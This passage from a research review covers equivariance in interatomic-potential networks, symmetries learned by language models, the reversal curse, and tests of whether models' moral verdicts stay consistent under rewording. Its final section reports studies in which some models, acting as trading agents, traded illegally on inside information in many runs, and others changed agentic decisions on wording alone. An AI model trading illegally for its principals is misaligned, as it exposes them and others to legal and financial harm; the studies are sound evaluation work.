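Many designers have nevertheless dropped the constraint. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes AlphaFold 3 as part of a recent trend toward unconstrained models that generate molecules and materials. The paper extends the approach to interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. It trains a general-purpose transformer with an objective that encourages equivariant internal features.

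Some symmetries are much easier to learn than others. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn a symmetry. It assumes that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström, a small fraction of an atom's width.

- **Reflections:** the original and one mirrored copy are enough.
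- **Rotations:** a neighboring atom 4 ångströms away can move anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4², or about 200, square ångströms. Dividing this area into squares 0.1 ångström wide gives about 20,000 copies, which is feasible with a large dataset.
- **Shifts:** a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide requires (10/0.1)³, or a million, copies.
- **Reordering:** 30 neighboring atoms can be listed in 30! ways, or about 3 × 10³², which rules out learning this symmetry by augmentation.

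This is why PET learns only the first two symmetries and has the others built in. Even a network described as unconstrained may rely on built-in symmetry where learning it would be impractical.

Bigi and colleagues trained a PET model with 730 million weights and tested it on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for predicting which crystals are stable. Its F1 score, which combines the share of stable crystals a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, was 0.924. eSEN, an equivariant model, scored 0.925, and the next three models scored between 0.906 and 0.921. PET also had the lowest error on a measure based on crystal vibrations.

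On SPICE, a collection of small molecules and parts of proteins, another PET model had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. PET trained for three times as many passes, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the two models used about the same total. This is hard to reconcile with a general law that unconstrained networks fall ever further behind, since eSEN had the best exponent in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments.

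Building in a symmetry can also limit what a network can represent. Equivariant networks usually restrict their features to low orders, because the computation needed for a straightforward way of combining features grows with the sixth power of the maximum order. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, tested the effects of this restriction on MACE, an equivariant network, using the electronic structure of slightly disordered gold crystals. MACE couldn't fit components whose order was beyond the reach of its features. It could fit components that it reached only by multiplying lower-order features, but its predictions of them for new structures were often no better than predicting zero.

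PET has no such cutoff. Abbott and colleagues trained it to predict electron density, how charge is distributed in molecules, and how atoms respond in magnetic resonance experiments. It matched or outperformed the published reference models and ran faster. Larger PET models had smaller prediction and equivariance errors.

By November 2026, neither approach had a clear overall advantage in accuracy. In *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) observe that models designed around physics and models borrowed from general machine learning often reach comparable accuracy. They show that one mathematical expansion can represent most of these models, including those that use attention. The models therefore differ more in how they are built and trained than in which interactions they can represent. They argue that a model's quality ultimately depends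 on its training data.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Models with similar accuracy can differ in how closely they follow a symmetry. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained models for properties that any correct potential must have, such as forces that rotate with the atoms. They converted each deviation d into a score between 0 and 1, using exp(−d/0.001) for the symmetry tests. Models from families with built-in rotational symmetry, such as MACE and NequIP, scored above 0.98 on rotation. PET and other models that have to learn the symmetry scored close to zero.

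This scale is strict, since a deviation of 0.01 gives a score below 0.0001. A score near zero therefore shows that the symmetry isn't exact, but the error may still be too small to matter in practice. Numerical precision also affects the scores, and only some MACE and DPA models could run at the higher of two precisions. But NequIP scored 0.997 at the lower precision, so rounding alone can't explain the low scores.

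The researchers also found large errors under reflection in several leading models, including some with built-in rotational symmetry. Models had not reliably learned reflection symmetry from large training sets, although by Bigi and colleagues' count, one mirrored copy of each structure would be enough to learn it.

Small violations of symmetry can change the outcome of a simulation. In one unstable arrangement of titanium atoms, the forces cancel by symmetry, so an equivariant model leaves the atoms where they are. PET's slight asymmetry pushes them toward a more stable arrangement. Bigi and colleagues consider this harmless and possibly useful, but it could cause errors in software that relies on a crystal's symmetry. When they used PET to adjust 256,963 crystal structures, 70 percent kept their original symmetry within a tolerance of 0.01 ångström, and 88 percent did within 0.1 ångström.

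### Speed, tuning and choice of benchmark

Speed explains part of the success of unconstrained models. They use standard operations that graphics processors run efficiently, so the same training budget allows more weights or more passes through the data. But speed can't explain Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results, in which the equivariant networks also scaled better per hour of training.

Differences in design and tuning probably matter more. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network was a basic design that passes messages between neighboring atoms, and it became less accurate as they added layers. They chose it because ordinary transformers trained unstably on this task. PET, by contrast, is a transformer that its developers have adapted to atoms. The basic network's exponent of 0.142 may therefore reflect a weak design as much as the lack of built-in symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also limited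 each network to a size that fit on one graphics processor, and they didn't study a form of pretraining that some successful unconstrained models use. The PET experiments don't provide an exponent, so they can't show how PET would compare with eSEN at much larger budgets.

Benchmarks can hide the remaining differences. The five leading models in Bigi and colleagues' comparison had F1 scores within 0.02 of one another. PET's published scores also come from averaging its predictions over many rotations. This restores much of the symmetry after training, but it noticeably improved only one measure, the accuracy of the predicted crystal structures. Models also differ in their training data, and a better dataset can be mistaken for a better architecture unless results are separated by dataset. *EquiformerV3* (2026), which introduces a new equivariant transformer, uses separate tables for models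 trained on one standard dataset and models trained on larger collections.

The evidence on atoms therefore indicates that, with enough data and rotated copies of it, a well-designed unconstrained network can learn rotational symmetry well enough to compete on accuracy with networks that have it built in. The unconstrained network doesn't learn the symmetry exactly, and whether learning it remains practical at larger scales is unresolved.

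### When the data have a preferred orientation

In these comparisons, the assumed symmetry was correct. When it is wrong, as when rotating a 6 turns it into a 9, an equivariant network's error cannot fall below a certain level. The network can also do worse when the symmetry is right but some orientations are more common in the data, because orientation may be a useful clue.

Lawrence and colleagues' test on ModelNet40, in which a classifier tries to tell original examples from randomly transformed ones, works on any dataset. For a finite group, the classifier can't reach 100 percent accuracy. Suppose digits are always upright and the group consists of the four quarter turns. A random turn then leaves a quarter of the transformed digits upright, and the classifier can't tell these from originals. Since the researchers transform half of the examples, these digits make up an eighth of the total,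 and the best possible score is 87.5 percent.

The researchers also compared networks on the original, unrotated test data. In the table, the unconstrained networks trained without augmentation.

| Dataset and task | Orientation test (%) | Unconstrained network | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 86.9 | 98.8% correct | 98.0% correct |
| ModelNet40, object category | 93.9 | 78.1% correct | 60.1% correct |
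| QM7b molecules, dipole vector | 89.7 | error 0.100 atomic units | error 0.041 atomic units |
| QM9 molecules, dipole strength | 98.3 | error 0.275 debye | error 0.131 debye |

All four datasets have strongly preferred orientations. QM9 does probably because the software that generated its molecules aligns them by default. A collection of catalyst surfaces also had clearly preferred orientations. The test works for other symmetry groups too. In a dataset of crystals written as text for language models, a classifier could tell the original order of the atoms from a random order 95 percent of the time.

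An equivariant network can't use any of this information. Lawrence and colleagues prove this by comparing two training sets, the original one and a version in which each example and its label have undergone their own arbitrary transformation g. Because the network f is equivariant, its output for gx is r(g)f(x), and the new label is r(g)y. If the loss depends only on how the output and the label compare, and not on their shared orientation, then

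loss(r(g)f(x), r(g)y) = loss(f(x), y).

This holds for every example and every setting of the weights, so the two training sets have the same total loss and the same gradients. Starting from the same weights, gradient descent takes identical steps on both, so training on upright chairs produces the same network as training on the same chairs in random orientations.

Whether losing this information hurts depends on how well orientation predicts the label. To measure this, the researchers predicted labels using only an estimate of each object's orientation. On ModelNet40, these predictions were correct 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent after random rotation. On three properties of QM9 molecules, orientation reduced the error by only 2 to 5 percent. When the researchers rotated each QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along a fixed axis, orientation became very informative,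 and an unconstrained network did better than an equivariant one.

This explains why the constraint can hurt, but not why it helps so much on molecules that are already aligned. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that it helps because the same chemical group can point in different directions in different molecules, even when the whole molecules are aligned. When they applied the orientation test to small neighborhoods of atoms from QM9, the score fell from 98.3 to 65.9 percent. An equivariant network can apply what it learns about a chemical group in one direction to the same group in any other direction. The researchers consider this explanation plausible, but they did not establish that this causes the improvement.

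Their theoretical results for linear regression are similarly mixed. When there are more examples than features, augmentation improves predictions on average, even if the data have preferred orientations. When there are more features than examples, as in many neural networks, augmentation can hurt. This happens when a few orientation-dependent features are strongly correlated with the invariant features that determine the answer, because augmentation prevents the model from using them as substitutes.

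The right choice also depends on where the network will be used. The unconstrained network is clearly better on upright furniture, but it failed on most randomly rotated shapes, while the equivariant network has the same accuracy in every orientation. A test set with the same preferred orientations as the training set would favor the network that hadn't learned the symmetry.

### Relaxing the constraint layer by layer

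A designer can also build in a symmetry and let training weaken it. In one common method, each layer computes

βf₁(x) + αf₂(x),

where f₁ is equivariant, f₂ is unconstrained, and α and β are adjustable numbers. If α is zero, the layer is exactly equivariant. Earlier versions of this approach required the designer to plan how α should change during training or to specify how much asymmetry to allow. Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, introduce a method, RECM, that sets α separately for each layer from the data.

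During training, RECM compares each layer's inputs and the correct final answers with transformed versions of both. If they differ consistently, α can stay above zero. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, α ends up no larger than a constant times the distance between the data distribution and its fully symmetric version, so α goes to zero if the data are symmetric.

They tested RECM on ModelNet40 with 300 points per object. On aligned shapes, an equivariant network classified 68 percent correctly, and RECM raised this to 90 percent by leaving some layers only partly constrained. On randomly rotated shapes, α approached zero in every layer, as the theory predicts, but accuracy still rose from 68 to 80 percent. The finished network was almost exactly equivariant, so the benefit must have come from the freedom it had during training. This supports another explanation for why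 unconstrained models succeed, which is that a strict constraint can block gradient descent's path to a good solution.

The gains are smaller in a harder task, generating the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules from lists of their bonds. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this task needs equivariance. In one pair of closely matched models, the equivariant version found 80.8 percent of the known shapes and the unconstrained version found 79.9 percent. However, 76.5 percent of the shapes the unconstrained version generated were close to a known one, compared with 75.3 percent for the equivariant version. With RECM added, the equivariant version found 80.6 percent of the known shapes, and 76.1 percent of the shapes it generated were close to a known one, a slightly better balance.

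RECM sets how far to relax the constraint by measuring the symmetry of the data, which may differ from the symmetry of the task. When the furniture in the data is aligned, RECM relaxes rotational symmetry. This improves accuracy on other aligned furniture but removes the guarantee that the network will treat the same objects alike in other orientations. The designer still has to decide which inputs the network should handle, because no one can tell from the data alone whether that guarantee is worth keeping.

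## Symmetries of text and symmetries of the world

A language model learns about months, stars and countries only from what people write about them. Any symmetry it learns from the statistics of word use is therefore a symmetry of the text, and it matches one in the world only if people's writing preserves the world's symmetry.

The months are the best-understood example. Moving every date forward by a month leaves the intervals between dates roughly unchanged. Language models place the months on a circle, where this move is a rotation. Networks trained on modular addition also develop circles, but their task is to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Language models are mostly trained to predict words, so their circle needs another explanation.

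### Twelve months on a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle for word embeddings, simple models that give each word a list of numbers, its vector. They start from counts. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other, here within 16 words. For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. The quantity

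Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

is therefore zero for unrelated words and positive for words that keep company more often than chance would predict. Training a word embedding amounts, to a good approximation, to choosing vectors whose inner products match these values.

In Wikipedia, M for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and February occur together about as often as November and December do. The 12-by-12 table of values is thus circulant, like the table of similarities in Perin and Deny's theory, so each wave again has an eigenvalue λₖ. If C(d) is the value for months d apart (counted the shorter way around the year), then

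λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(30°kd),

where d runs from 0 to 11 and k is the number of times the wave repeats in a year. The best vectors use these waves as coordinates, each scaled by the square root of its λ. Up to a common factor, month m gets the vector

(√λ₁ cos(30°m), √λ₁ sin(30°m), √λ₂ cos(60°m), √λ₂ sin(60°m), ...).

The first two coordinates place the twelve months on a circle, 30 degrees apart.

The circle stands out because slow waves have the largest λ when nearby months occur together most. Suppose, for illustration, that C(d) starts at 1 and halves with each additional month:

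| Repeats per year (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λₖ | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The wave with k = 0 has the same value for every month, so it doesn't distinguish them. The pair with k = 1 dominates the rest, so a two-dimensional plot of the vectors shows a circle. A third dimension adds a wave with k = 2, which bends the circle into the saddle shape of a Pringle.

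Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion weights. The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't wrap around, and slow waves across the map for the US states. Both predictions agreed well with the embeddings and with Gemma. The proof covers only word embeddings, so the agreement with Gemma is an empirical finding.

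### Erasing the direct evidence

The researchers then removed the counts this derivation depends on. They set M to zero for every pair of months, which simulates deleting all sentences that name two months. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors were close to the erased values.

Their explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word i has a favorite time of year tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is a bump centered on zero. Averaging over the year gives

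Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the difference between the two times. The symmetry therefore extends to the whole seasonal vocabulary. The λ of its main waves grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the erased block always has 144 entries. The vectors had 1,000 numbers each for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, so they had room only for the strongest patterns. They kept the seasonal waves and couldn't reproduce the small block of zeros.

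A smaller test supports this explanation. With the month pairs still erased, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead failed to recover it, and the months came out in the wrong order.

This robustness is encouraging, because a real feature of the world affects so many words that no single gap in the text removes all the evidence of it. But a bias that affects the whole vocabulary would be just as robust. For example, English text links skiing with December because most people who write in English live in the Northern Hemisphere, whereas people in New Zealand ski in July.

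### Chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory from shifts to other groups. They prove that if M has the same value for words x and y as for gx and gy, for every g in the group, then the word vectors consist of entries from the matrices of the group's irreps. For the months, the irreps are the waves above. The text determines the size of each shape that the group allows.

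Their musical example shows how much the second part matters. The 24 major and minor chords have a symmetry group that contains transposition, which moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor. In 371 chorales by Bach, this symmetry accounts for 82 percent of the variation in how often chords occur near each other. The largest wave has frequency 5, so it turns by 150 degrees for each semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbors, as in the circle of fifths. Chords a semitone apart are neighbors on the keyboard but end up far from each other here, because the geometry follows Bach's use of the chords rather than their pitch.

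The most striking case is the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models unfinished sentences such as "in star atlases X lies close to", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They fitted linear probes to estimate each object's position on the celestial sphere, then tested the probes on objects left out of the fit. The probes worked well in six of the seven models, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

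Storan and colleagues explain this sphere with the rotation group. Waves on a sphere come in sets of three, five, seven and so on, and the first set is the three coordinates of a point. If the angle between two objects determines how often writers mention them together, the first three coordinates of the vectors should form a sphere, and the larger sets should follow in order. Five of the seven models showed this order.

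The researchers also looked for the pattern directly in text. They found it weakly in four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words and punctuation marks. They did not find it in a Wikipedia sample 130 times as large, because words such as the names of constellations mostly had other meanings there. The researchers had picked the four guides out of 24 astronomy books because their word counts matched the sky, so the result does not show that most astronomy writing contains the pattern. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a sphere as clear as the one in Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights.

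The stars in the experiment do not lie on a sphere in space. Their distances from Earth differ by a factor of about a thousand, and two stars that are neighbors in the sky may be hundreds of light-years apart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no consistent trace of distance in the models' spheres. The models have learned the symmetry of the sky as seen from Earth, which is how stargazers describe the stars.

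It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for. It nearly disappeared from the main directions of activity when the prompts were about an object's age or discovery. The one model without a clear sphere, gpt-oss-120b, could still give the coordinates of more than 70 percent of the objects to within one degree when asked. The absence of a geometric pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

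### Where people write unevenly

If representations follow the text, uneven writing about the world should distort them. Writing less about something doesn't distort the geometry by itself, because M compares Pᵢⱼ with PᵢPⱼ. If writers mentioned one year half as often but with the same words in the same proportions, both quantities would halve and M would stay the same. Fewer mentions make the estimate noisier, as in the stargazing guides, but only a change in those proportions would distort the geometry systematically.

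Karkada and colleagues found that the curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them, even though a year of war is as long as any other. The word "May" sits off the circle of months in word embeddings because it also expresses permission. The same distortion appeared in Gemma when the prompt was the word alone, but it faded from layer to layer when the prompt began "The month of the year is". Context can therefore correct for a word's second meaning, but it is less clear that it could correct for uneven coverage of history.

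Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, found a larger distortion of time. They asked twelve language models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. For most of the larger models, the best of three simple predictors was a logarithmic scale centered on the present:

distance = |log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j||,

for two years i and j on the same side of 2025. On this scale, 2005 and 2015 are about 28 times as far apart as 1615 and 1625. Three separate text embedding models also arranged the years unevenly, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the pattern comes from the training text. This seems to conflict with the finding that shared mentions of years depend mainly on the interval. But a rating of similarity is a different measure from a count of shared mentions, and the researchers fixed the center at 2025 instead of estimating it as part of the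 fit.

The evidence about places comes from models' answers. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested models on recovering the routes of real journeys and reports that performance differed by up to 50 percent between regions, for example between Africa and North America. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, reports the lowest scores on African and Asian content across all model families and sizes. South America is among the weaker regions in the first study but among the stronger ones in the second. Both papers attribute the gaps to the makeup of the training text. Poor answers about a region don't show that a model's internal map of it is distorted. Karkada and colleagues did test such a map, but only on the 48 contiguous US states. Repeating their test on a region that English speakers rarely write about would be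 more informative.

People's uneven attention to different subjects may affect a model's access to facts more than its storage of them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-viewed. Without step-by-step reasoning, it could reliably answer questions about 63.3 percent of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6 percent of those from the most-viewed.

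In all these cases, a calendar, a star chart or an encyclopedia shows where a model is wrong about the world, but there is no such agreed reference for moral judgments.

### Facts that the text gives in one order

Counts of shared mentions ignore word order, since Pᵢⱼ equals Pⱼᵢ. But most language models learn to predict each word from the ones before it, so order matters. "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" state the same fact. A model that had learned this symmetry of marriage would need to see only one of these sentences to infer the other.

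Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that models of the time needed to be trained on a fact in both orders. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When given a description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7 percent of the time if the training sentences had also put the description first. If they had put the name first, its accuracy was zero, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Including other facts in both orders didn't help. Models could easily reverse a fact in the prompt, but they didn't apply the same rule to facts in their training data.

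Exchanging the two names is not always enough to test reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid reversal also needs the inverse relation, such as "wife" for "husband". Otherwise a model may score well by reversing statements that it shouldn't reverse.

### Why training leaves out the reverse

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to which of the possible solutions gradient descent reaches. In the one-layer transformer they analyze, one set of weights leads from Alice to Bob and another from Bob to Alice. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" builds up the first set. They prove that, under their assumptions, the second set ends up giving every candidate wife the same score.

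Their remedy adds sentences that contain no new facts, such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". A simplified version with one couple shows why this can work. Each entry is the strength of the connection from the person in the question to a possible answer, and x is the reverse connection, which no training sentence tests. (The words for the relation, left out here, determine whether the answer is the spouse or the same person.)

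| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer "Alice"** | 1 | x |
| **Answer "Bob"** | 1 | 1 |

In this model, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that is low when its rows are multiples of one another. Without the added sentences, the two diagonal entries are zero and the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0. With them, the norm for x between 0 and 1 is √(x² − 2x + 5), which falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so training fills in the reverse connection. As with the overlapping groups, several rules fit the original data, and adding a few uninformative sentences changes which one gradient descent tends toward.

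The remedy worked only partly in a real model. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on 100 invented couples, and its accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to about 50 percent. Accuracy approached 100 percent when each name was a single token, the unit in which a model reads text, but was only 10 percent when names had three tokens. The wording of the added sentences also mattered. When the sentences for both spouses had the plain form "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts and often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob.

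Other remedies change the data or the training objective. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) lists several, including reordering the parts of sentences and having a language model write out the reversed facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training that hides words anywhere in a sentence and has the model restore them. This raised accuracy on reversed questions to between 17 and 100 percent, depending on the model and on which of three sets of artificial facts was used. When the researchers never hid the name that comes first in a fact, accuracy fell to zero on all three sets. The model had to be trained to predict that name from the rest of the sentence, which is close to training on the reversed fact.

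They also compared the models' internal activity for a fact with that for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't reliably tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. The models seem to store two separate entries instead of one symmetric fact, although the entries could still be connected nonlinearly.

### Whether current models still fail

The gap persisted in leading models in early 2026, but it was much smaller. Calderon and colleagues asked each model about facts it had stored, both in the order of the Wikipedia text and in reverse. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts in the original order and 74 percent in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. Reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

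In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. Another possible explanation is that when "Alice" is among the options, a model can check whether Alice's husband is Bob, which uses only the direction it learned. Step-by-step reasoning may help in the same way, by producing candidates to check.

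The small gap also doesn't show that newer models infer reversed facts after seeing only one order. Berglund and colleagues controlled which order their models saw, but many facts on Wikipedia appear elsewhere in both orders. A larger training set can close much of the gap just by containing more of the reversed sentences.

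## Tests of whether moral judgments ignore irrelevant changes

Researchers can test a model's moral judgments for symmetry without a list of correct verdicts, which no reference work provides. If a model blames a woman for missing her sister's wedding, then absolves her when the same facts are reworded, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Researchers do have to decide that the change was irrelevant, which is harder for changes other than rewording.

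### Which changes should leave a verdict alone

Let x be a description of a moral problem and f(x) the model's verdict on it. If g is a change that makes no moral difference, the model should satisfy the condition for equivariance, f(gx) = r(g)f(x), where r(g) is the corresponding change to the verdict. Rewording the problem should leave the verdict unchanged. Swapping options A and B should change the answer from A to B, because the better option now has the other letter. When the other party tells the story, "the narrator is at fault" should become "the other person is at fault". On many moral views, the identity of the people affected is also irrelevant, so a model that would save five Kenyans over one Norwegian should also save five Norwegians over one Kenyan.

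In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) require a coherent policy's verdicts to stay the same while the morally relevant features do, and to respond when those features change. They add the second requirement because a model that blames the narrator of every story is perfectly invariant to rewording.

Someone has to say which features are relevant, and that is itself a moral question. Many changes that look irrelevant also carry some information:

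| Change | Symmetric response | Why the change might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts in other words | Same verdict | "Took" and "stole" imply different facts |
| Options in the other order | Same option | No reason |
| Story told by the other party | Same person blamed | Each side leaves out different things |
| Friends side with the narrator | Same verdict | The friends may know more than the story tells |
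| Victims from another country | Equal value for each life | Some views allow special duties to compatriots |

People can settle the similar disagreement over 6 and 9 by looking at how they read digits, but they have no comparable way to settle whether nationality matters. Even so, special duties to compatriots can't easily justify unequal treatment by a language model, which has no compatriots.

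### Rewording the facts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. A fifth model then rewrote each post in eleven ways, and the four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all of them preserved the core conflict.

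The table shows how often a verdict differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post. The last three rows show results for changes to the instructions, with the post unchanged.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial detail added, altered or removed | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Different point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
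| Persuasive sentence added | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
| Explanation before verdict | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
| No instructions or labels | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55 |

Trivial edits, such as a remark about the weather, had little effect. Even without edits, three runs of the same model disagreed on 8.3 percent of posts, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of trivial edits is within this noise. But a single rerun differs from the usual verdict less often than three runs disagree with each other, so the edits probably had a small effect. The evidence for this is clearest in GPT-4.1, whose three runs disagreed on only 3.9 percent of posts.

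Those edits left most of the text intact, but Libert and colleagues reworded three whole scenarios in which a model acts as an agent. In the first, the model detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene before a legal review. In the second, it decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it can answer a customer's question about data policy or just send a link. They wrote five versions of each scenario at each of five levels of stakes, and ran each of nine models 100 times on every version.

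At one level of stakes, changing the wording shifted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 percentage points. The largest difference was 97 points for GPT-5.4 and above 50 for eight of the nine models. These are the largest differences among 15 cases per model, so the typical effect is smaller. But all versions had the same numbers and morally relevant facts, so the differences are strong evidence of a missing symmetry.

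The same models did respond to relevant facts. As the price of the upgrade rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending it in 96 percent of runs to 2 percent. But the model could also be too rigid. In the data policy scenario, it disclosed the information almost every time, whatever the wording. It often still disclosed the information after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online, although these facts should have affected its decision.

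### Four models that moved and three that didn't

Libert and colleagues also tested seven models on a published scenario in which a trading agent can trade illegally on inside information. They varied names, tools, formatting and wording. These changes strongly affected four models. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in 0 to 88.7 percent of runs, depending on the version of the scenario, and the rates for DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 varied by 49 to 71 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded illegally in 27,000 runs.

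Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for this null result. The three models may reliably treat insider trading as wrong however it is described, or their training may have taught them to recognize this well-known scenario and refuse, which might not help with other dilemmas. The data fit both explanations because all the versions kept the structure of the original.

In the newer scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, later models from two of the same companies, were among the most sensitive to wording, so steadiness about insider trading evidently doesn't guarantee steadiness elsewhere. But these scenarios were designed to have two defensible answers, and a model may be steady only when the answer is clear. A more direct test would add a fact that makes the trade legal, such as that the information is already public. A model that refuses because of the law should then be willing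 to trade, while one that merely recognizes the scenario would probably still refuse.

### Changing the instructions

The clearest failure in the forum experiment came when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions into the system message, where developers can put standing instructions separate from what the user writes. The instructions, facts, and question stayed the same, but 22.5 percent of verdicts changed.

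The researchers conclude that instructions matter more than how a post tells its story, but the rows of the table aren't directly comparable. The last three rows come from 100 original posts, which they chose so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were evenly divided among four categories. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and these were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of borderline cases, where any change is likely to alter the verdict.

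Asking for an explanation before the verdict is also a weaker test of symmetry, because writing out reasons can improve a judgment. People change their minds this way too. Still, four models trained to reason at length changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts across the different instructions.

Removing the instructions altogether changes the question, because the models are no longer asked for a verdict. They mostly gave supportive advice, and the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. Another 21 percent of answers gave no verdict. Part of the 55 percent flip rate in the table is measurement error, because another model had to sort the free advice into the five categories. Two people who did the same task agreed on 66.1 percent of answers, and on 88.7 percent when they only had to say whether the advice blamed the narrator. The fall in blame is therefore more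 reliable than the exact flip rate, and it shows that a fixed set of labels can produce condemnation that the model wouldn't otherwise express.

The criteria in a prompt also affect models' choices. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 models four options, two of which were ways out of the original dilemma. All 12 chose these alternatives more often when the prompt mentioned feasibility and resolving the conflict than when it was neutral. The two prompts set different criteria, so this difference shows sensitivity to instructions.

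### Changing who tells the story

Retelling a post from another point of view changed almost a quarter of verdicts. Third-person versions changed 27.3 percent, and first-person versions that replaced the forum's jargon with "Am I at fault?" changed 21.3 percent. Verdicts on 37.9 percent of the dilemmas stayed the same under trivial edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

Some of these flips may be reasonable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an action seems or how close the people are. The forum's jargon may also prompt a model to predict what the forum's users would say. The result is good evidence that verdicts depend on how a story is narrated, but it can't show how much of that dependence is a mistake.

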